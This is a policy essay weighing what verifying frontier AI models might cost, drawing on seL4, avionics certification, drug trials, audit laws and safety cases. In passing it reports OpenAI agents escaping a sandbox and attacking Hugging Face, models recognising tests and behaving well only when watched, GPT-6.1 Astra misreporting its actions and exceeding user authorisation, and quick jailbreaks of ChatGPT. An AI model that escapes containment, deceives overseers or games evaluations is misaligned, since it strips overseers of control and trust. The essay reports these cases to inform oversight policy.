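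Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for "an extra year or two", which is about 15 to 30 times the length of OpenAI's two pauses combined. According to Gan, Amodei wants developers to spend that time on safety research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei that developers need to slow the pace. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, but neither promised a year's delay.

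Developers and the US government have also refused some delays. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A delay, like an expense, puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't share it. A company can probably catch up after a two-week pause, but may not after a year.

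A government could remove that problem by making every developer wait, but President Trump has rejected the idea. He said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. The longest delays anyone has accepted are therefore the ones developers chose themselves, which lasted weeks.

### Laws and agreements that require audits

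Illinois has gone furthest among US states. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

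The law applies to developers based anywhere if people in Illinois can use their models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed this threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The audit covers the developer rather than each model, so its cost should grow more slowly than the number of models.

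According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and assesses its internal controls for meeting them. The Act requires the developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An auditor would therefore probably look at interpretability work only if the developer had promised it in the framework, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must be competent and free of conflicts of interest.

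The state does not seem to have published a cost estimate for the audits. If they cost about 0.12% of revenue, as financial audits do, the smallest developer covered would pay around $600,000 a year. Adding a $25 million interpretability audit would raise the total to about 5% of its revenue. Like the Sarbanes-Oxley exemption, the revenue threshold spares small companies, so the law's passage shows only that legislators are willing to impose audit costs on large ones.

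California and New York have frontier AI laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. As introduced in 2025, a California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct. A register can make audits more trustworthy, but it does not require developers to pay for them.

The only federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the reports.

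The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. The accord also does not specify what an auditor must test. A company could keep its promise with a quick review of its procedures or with months of work on a model's internals, at very different costs. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls, wrote in November of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells the kind of assessment that stricter rules would require, but the concern is reasonable because the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

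The accord may still lead to something firmer. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October. But the firm describes the administration's approach as light, and Trump called it "self-policing".

The EU has the strongest legal power to look inside a model. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and test how they respond to attack, at their own expense. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access through the developer's API or other technical means, including access to source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if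 that is more. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, 24 times the middle estimate for an audit.

The Commission can order such an evaluation only when the developer's documents do not settle whether it has complied, or to investigate a serious risk, for instance after a warning from the Commission's scientific advisers. Whether "technical means" includes recording a model's activations is untested. According to the Council of the EU, the 2026 amendments to the Act also put the AI Office, a part of the Commission, in charge of overseeing many systems built on general-purpose models.

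None of these rules makes a developer pay for a regular examination of its model's internals.

| Rule | Who pays | What the check covers | Does it require a look inside the model? | Official cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the Act, internal controls | No, unless the developer has promised one | None known |
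| California AB 1405, as introduced | Not specified, since it requires no audit | Registration and conduct of auditors | No | None known |
| White House accord, voluntary | The six companies that signed | Whether controls and monitoring work | No, the companies and auditors decide | None known |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, for their own evaluations | Compliance and serious risks | Only if the Commission demands access | None known |
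| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | Testing, data, documents, human oversight | No | About €3,000–7,500 for verifying a €170,000 system |

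## How well each comparison fits frontier AI

To require an audit of a model's internals, a government would have to decide what the auditor checks, what the approval covers, and when the developer must repeat the work. The seL4 team, the aviation authorities and the FDA have each answered these questions for the products they verify or regulate. The costs of verifying those products are a useful guide for AI only if frontier models resemble them in the ways that determine cost.

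| Technical point | seL4 proof | DO-178C | Clinical trials | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a specification? | Yes, for everything the kernel does | Yes, though requirements can be wrong | Only for the outcome in patients | Only for narrow properties |
| Mechanism or behaviour? | Mechanism | Mostly behaviour, checked against the code's structure | Behaviour | Behaviour, plus partial evidence on mechanism from an interpretability audit |
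| Does the evidence survive an update? | No, and re-proving can cost more than the change | Partly, if engineers can isolate the change | The compound rarely changes | Mostly no, though tools carry over |
| What is the unit of approval? | One version of the code, with no authority involved | Software as part of an aircraft | One compound for one use | Unsettled |
| What does a month's delay cost? | About $0.2 million in salaries | Little, unless the software holds up the aircraft | About $9 million, plus lost sales | About $300 million in the worked example below |

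### Whether there is a specification

The seL4 specification covers every operation the kernel offers, so the team knew exactly what it had to prove. Avionics companies also write requirements, but these are a common source of errors. A drug company has no specification for its molecule, only a target outcome in patients, such as fewer deaths within a year.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, show how hard specification becomes for a general-purpose model. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the user and the world, so a precise rule would need a detailed model of both. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. This rule is shorter, but checking it means extracting the chatbot's beliefs from its internal computations, which is close to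 what an audit for deception tries to do.

Dalrymple and colleagues still want developers to aim for something like proof. Their scheme has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system or its outputs against the specification. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that dangerous AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices.

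Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If that model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, then the specification holds in the real world with probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If the world model has an error rate of one in a million per step, the guarantee for a 10,000-step task is 99%. At one in 10,000, it falls to 37%. Even a correct proof can therefore give only a weak guarantee for a long-running agent if the world model is modestly inaccurate.

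Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, for internal faults, but the check did not cover the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the worst AI threats. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 simulated minutes, while predicting the effect of a new virus might require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years.

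A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a claim nobody had made, because the proposal was for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do give that example, but they also describe a broader system that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a bound. Dickson's objection is strong against the broader proposal but weak against the narrower one.

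Steve Omohundro, an advocate of proof, replied in the comments on *limitations on formal verification for ai safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also expected AI to make proofs fast and cheap. The seL4 and Iris results described earlier largely support him on the cost of proofs, but they don't address the specification, which people wrote in both cases. Another commenter gave the example of proving that a program will never set off an unknown bug in some old database server elsewhere on the internet. To state that requirement, an engineer would have to describe every way the program could harm everything else.

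Omohundro wants to secure the software, hardware and cryptography around AI systems, which is a narrower goal than proving a model safe. The seL4 comparison fits this goal well. In July's Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to contain them. A sandbox is ordinary software with a definable job, and a proof of its isolation would hold whatever the model inside it tried to do, provided the hardware behaved as the proof assumed.

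*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. It argues that using only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. That criticism doesn't apply to using proofs for sandboxes, since developers could do so and still sell general-purpose models.

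### Mechanism or behaviour

The seL4 proof covers the mechanism, while drug trials test only behaviour. DO-178C falls in between, because its coverage rules tie tests of behaviour to the program's structure.

Behavioural evidence is weaker for an AI model than for a drug, partly because a model may recognise a test, which a drug can't do. Apollo Research saw frequent signs that Claude Opus 4.6 did so. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system may behave well because it has detected features found only in the test environment. They add that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months. People also try to make models misbehave, whereas patients don't usually look for ways to make a drug harm them.

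Even without such complications, testing gives weaker bounds than people often assume. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car drives a million miles without human intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier for vaccine side effects, 95% confidence in that bound would take three million such miles. The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

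An interpretability audit looks for mechanisms, as a proof does, but covers only some of them. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another advocate of proof, describes how interpretability and proof could be combined. In a toy example, his team trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn what the network had learned into a short program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this approach would be easier than theirs for large systems, because a skilled policy can be far more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

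Developers have begun to use some evidence about their models' internal mechanisms continuously. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token they generate in many internal training and testing tasks, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. But monitoring looks for known warning signs while a model works, whereas an audit also looks for problems nobody has yet learned to recognise.

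### What survives an update

Avionics companies can sometimes isolate a change and retest only the code it affects. Drug companies mostly avoid retesting because the molecule stays the same for decades, though a new use usually needs new trials.

Frontier models change faster than any of these products. The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready less than a month after that model came out. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the new version was worse than its predecessor because it was less honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Anyone relying on tests of GPT-6 Astra would have missed both faults, although the two models are closely related.

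A thorough set of tests costs about as much for the tenth model as for the first, which tempts developers to cut corners. Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in proof because specifications and verifiers can be reused, so checking each later system could cost much less. The seL4 record only partly supports this. Its specification and tools were reusable, but proving a large change still took several times as much work as building it.

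Their argument is stronger when the verifier checks a model's outputs instead of its weights. A new model could then replace the old one behind the same verifier, just as a new program can run on the same seL4 kernel. The recurring cost would move from each update to each use, because every output would need its own proof or bound. That may be affordable for tasks such as translating a program into another language, where a computer can check that the translation behaves the same way as the original. It would not work for open-ended conversation, because nobody has a specification for it.

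### What the authority approves

The FAA approves software as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, so it knows what the software will control. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, at particular doses. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, though there is often little evidence for those uses. Nearly every use of a general-purpose model would be like these unapproved uses of a drug, because customers decide what to do with the model after release.

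*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving the model anyway. Its scheme borrows mainly from the FAA's approval of aircraft types and applies to any model whose planned training exceeds a computing threshold:

1. Before training, the developer gives the regulator details of the model, a timeline, a forecast of its capabilities and proof of its safety and security measures. The regulator then authorises training.
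2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If they satisfy the requirements, the regulator sets the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The argument for approval draws on the history of drugs and aircraft. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* also reports that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out two crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019,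 of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, the software worked as designed but acted on a faulty sensor reading.

*Certified Safe* names several obstacles to its scheme. The regulator would need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments for each, and neither exists yet. In 1937 the company failed to run a poison test that chemists already knew how to do, but there is no equally established test for deception in an AI model. A computing threshold may also catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and the process could burden developers enough to slow innovation.

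Another obstacle is unsanctioned use inside the company, where AI differs clearly from drugs. An unapproved drug in a laboratory harms almost nobody, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any sale. This is why the scheme starts before training. OpenAI has since described a staged process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from sealed research environments to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. This resembles the phases of a clinical trial, in which more people take the drug at each step. However, small trials limit the harm because a drug can hurt only those who take it, whereas a model that escapes its sandbox can affect people outside the test.

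Approval could also cover a level of capability instead of a single model. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before building systems that cross agreed thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. An update that stayed below the next threshold would presumably need no new approval, which would solve much of the problem of frequent releases.

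This approach needs a trustworthy measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity values are hard to compare across laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a further problem, which is that a model can become less honest than its predecessor without crossing any threshold.

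Tegmark argues that releasing artificial general intelligence (a system that could do most of what people can) without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. But drug trials give statistical estimates for the patients and doses tested, and a trial of 30,000 people can miss a rare harm. The comparison therefore supports requiring measured risks more than it supports requiring proof of safety.

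### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike DO-178C, which lists objectives that every company must meet, a safety case lets the developer choose the argument, which then has to convince a reviewer. Safety cases suit a field without an agreed list of tests. A developer could argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that a sandbox and monitors would stop it from using one, and could combine proofs, tests and interpretability work in the same argument.

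OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, or a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the review process. A staff member who did not write the safety case looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem such as a security flaw undermines the safety case, OpenAI pauses the affected runs.

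That last rule is a sensible way to handle updates, because the evidence lapses when one of its assumptions fails. The dissenting report provides something close to the independence that DO-178C requires for some objectives. In aviation, however, company engineers who approve data do so on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA can withdraw that authority. OpenAI's reviewers are executives of the company that wants to release the model. Auditors are to have access to the case, but OpenAI has not given any outside body the power to stop a run.

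OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complicated behaviour. OpenAI's guidelines also do not cover internal or public use of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Thezvi doubts the plan would be enough but considers it far ahead of current practice. OpenAI later said that safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of good behaviour slow its releases, but it has not said by how much.

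### A worked example

A hypothetical developer spends $5 billion on research, including $1 billion on a final training run. The table applies ratios from earlier sections to both amounts. The clinical share is the 68% of a drug's direct cost that goes to trials, and the 75% is Brat's figure for flight software. The second column converts both shares into burdens.

| Ratio | Dollars per dollar of building | On the final run ($1 billion) | On all research ($5 billion) |
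|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope's computing, 15% | 0.15 | $150 million | $750 million |
| Avionics surcharge, 25–40% | 0.25–0.40 | $250–400 million | $1.25–2 billion |
| Drug sector's clinical share, 68% | 2.1 | $2.1 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Avionics verification share, 75% | 3 | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| seL4's burden, without reusable tools | 5 | $5 billion | $25 billion |

The largest figure is 167 times the smallest. The cost base accounts for a factor of 5, and the choice of field for the remaining factor of 33.

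Gemma Scope's 15% is a percentage of one model's training run, so applying it to the whole research budget makes the audit estimate five times larger for no technical reason. A research budget includes failed experiments, so the comparable clinical share is the 60.5% that counts failed drugs, not the 68% that leaves them out. Using 60.5% lowers the drug-based estimate for the whole research budget to about $7.7 billion. The avionics and seL4 figures cover design as well as final construction, so the best base for them lies somewhere between the training run alone and the whole research budget.

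Auditors also would not know how to spend the larger sums. At $500,000 a person-year, $3 billion would pay for 6,000 person-years, or 300 times the staff in the middle estimate for an audit. An avionics company spends a large share on verification because DO-178C lists the work and the work is expensive. Nobody has written an equivalent list for a model's internals. The earlier middle and high estimates, which start from tasks, are $160 million and $350 million for a $1 billion training run. Only the two cheapest rows on the narrower base are close to them.

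Delaying a release can cost a developer more than the audit. If the developer earns $1.5 billion a month from its current models and would earn $1.8 billion after releasing a new one, a month's delay costs $300 million in revenue. Counting all $1.8 billion would overstate the loss sixfold, because customers can keep using the old models. The lost profit is less than $300 million, since the developer avoids the cost of serving the extra customers.

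Including that month's delay triples the cost of an audit priced at 15% of the run, from $150 million to $450 million. It adds only a tenth to the cost of an audit that makes up 75% of the combined cost of run and audit. If the delay only postponed the developer's sales, and the new model still brought in an extra $300 million a month for a full year, the developer would lose about $33 million in interest, at 11% a year.

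Delay costs less in the other fields. The seL4 team had no customers waiting, so a month's delay would have cost the salaries of perhaps ten people. For a drug, a month costs about $1.7 million to keep a phase 3 trial running and $7 million in capital costs. If the drug would earn $1 billion a year, the company also loses about $83 million of sales at the end of its patent. Late avionics software costs little if another part of the aircraft is also late. If the software alone held up an aircraft on which the company had already spent $10 billion, a month would cost about $92 million at the same 11% a year.

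Developers have nevertheless accepted some delay. InfoCom reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch it had postponed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons unrelated to any security incident. In the worked example, a six-week delay that carried through to release would cost about $410 million, more than the high estimate for an audit.

### What each comparison predicts

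If seL4 is the right comparison, developers will spend several times the cost of building a component on verifying it, but only for small components on which everything else depends, such as sandboxes and monitors, and not for the model. It would count against this comparison if developers kept relying on tested but unproved sandboxes after further escapes, even though AI had made the proofs cheap. It would also count against it if a developer proved a useful safety property of a whole frontier model and was willing to pay as much to do the same for its next model.

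The avionics comparison implies that developers will accept an extra cost of 25–40%, and more for the most dangerous systems, if an authority sets the same objectives for everyone. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring is close to that range, though it applies only to part of the company's computing. The comparison would look too optimistic if a large market imposed a cost of this size and developers withdrew their models from it. It would also fail if developers avoided most of the cost by presenting each new model as a minor update to an approved one.

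Clinical trials suggest a much higher limit on acceptable verification costs, since verifying a drug costs more than the rest of its development and takes years. Society accepted this after deaths that the public could see. If people clearly blamed a deadly accident on AI, and lawmakers then required no approval or dropped the requirement because the wait cost too much, that would be evidence against the comparison. Developers have so far accepted delays of weeks, but this is weak evidence against the comparison because no such accident has happened yet.

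Safety cases don't imply any fixed share of costs for verification. Under the version OpenAI has published, developers will bear whatever cost their own senior reviewers find reasonable, which can include giving up a release, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This approach depends on reviewers being willing to veto a run that the company badly wants. Outside evaluators repeatedly finding serious faults in runs that every reviewer had approved would be strong evidence that the reviewers were setting the acceptable cost too low.
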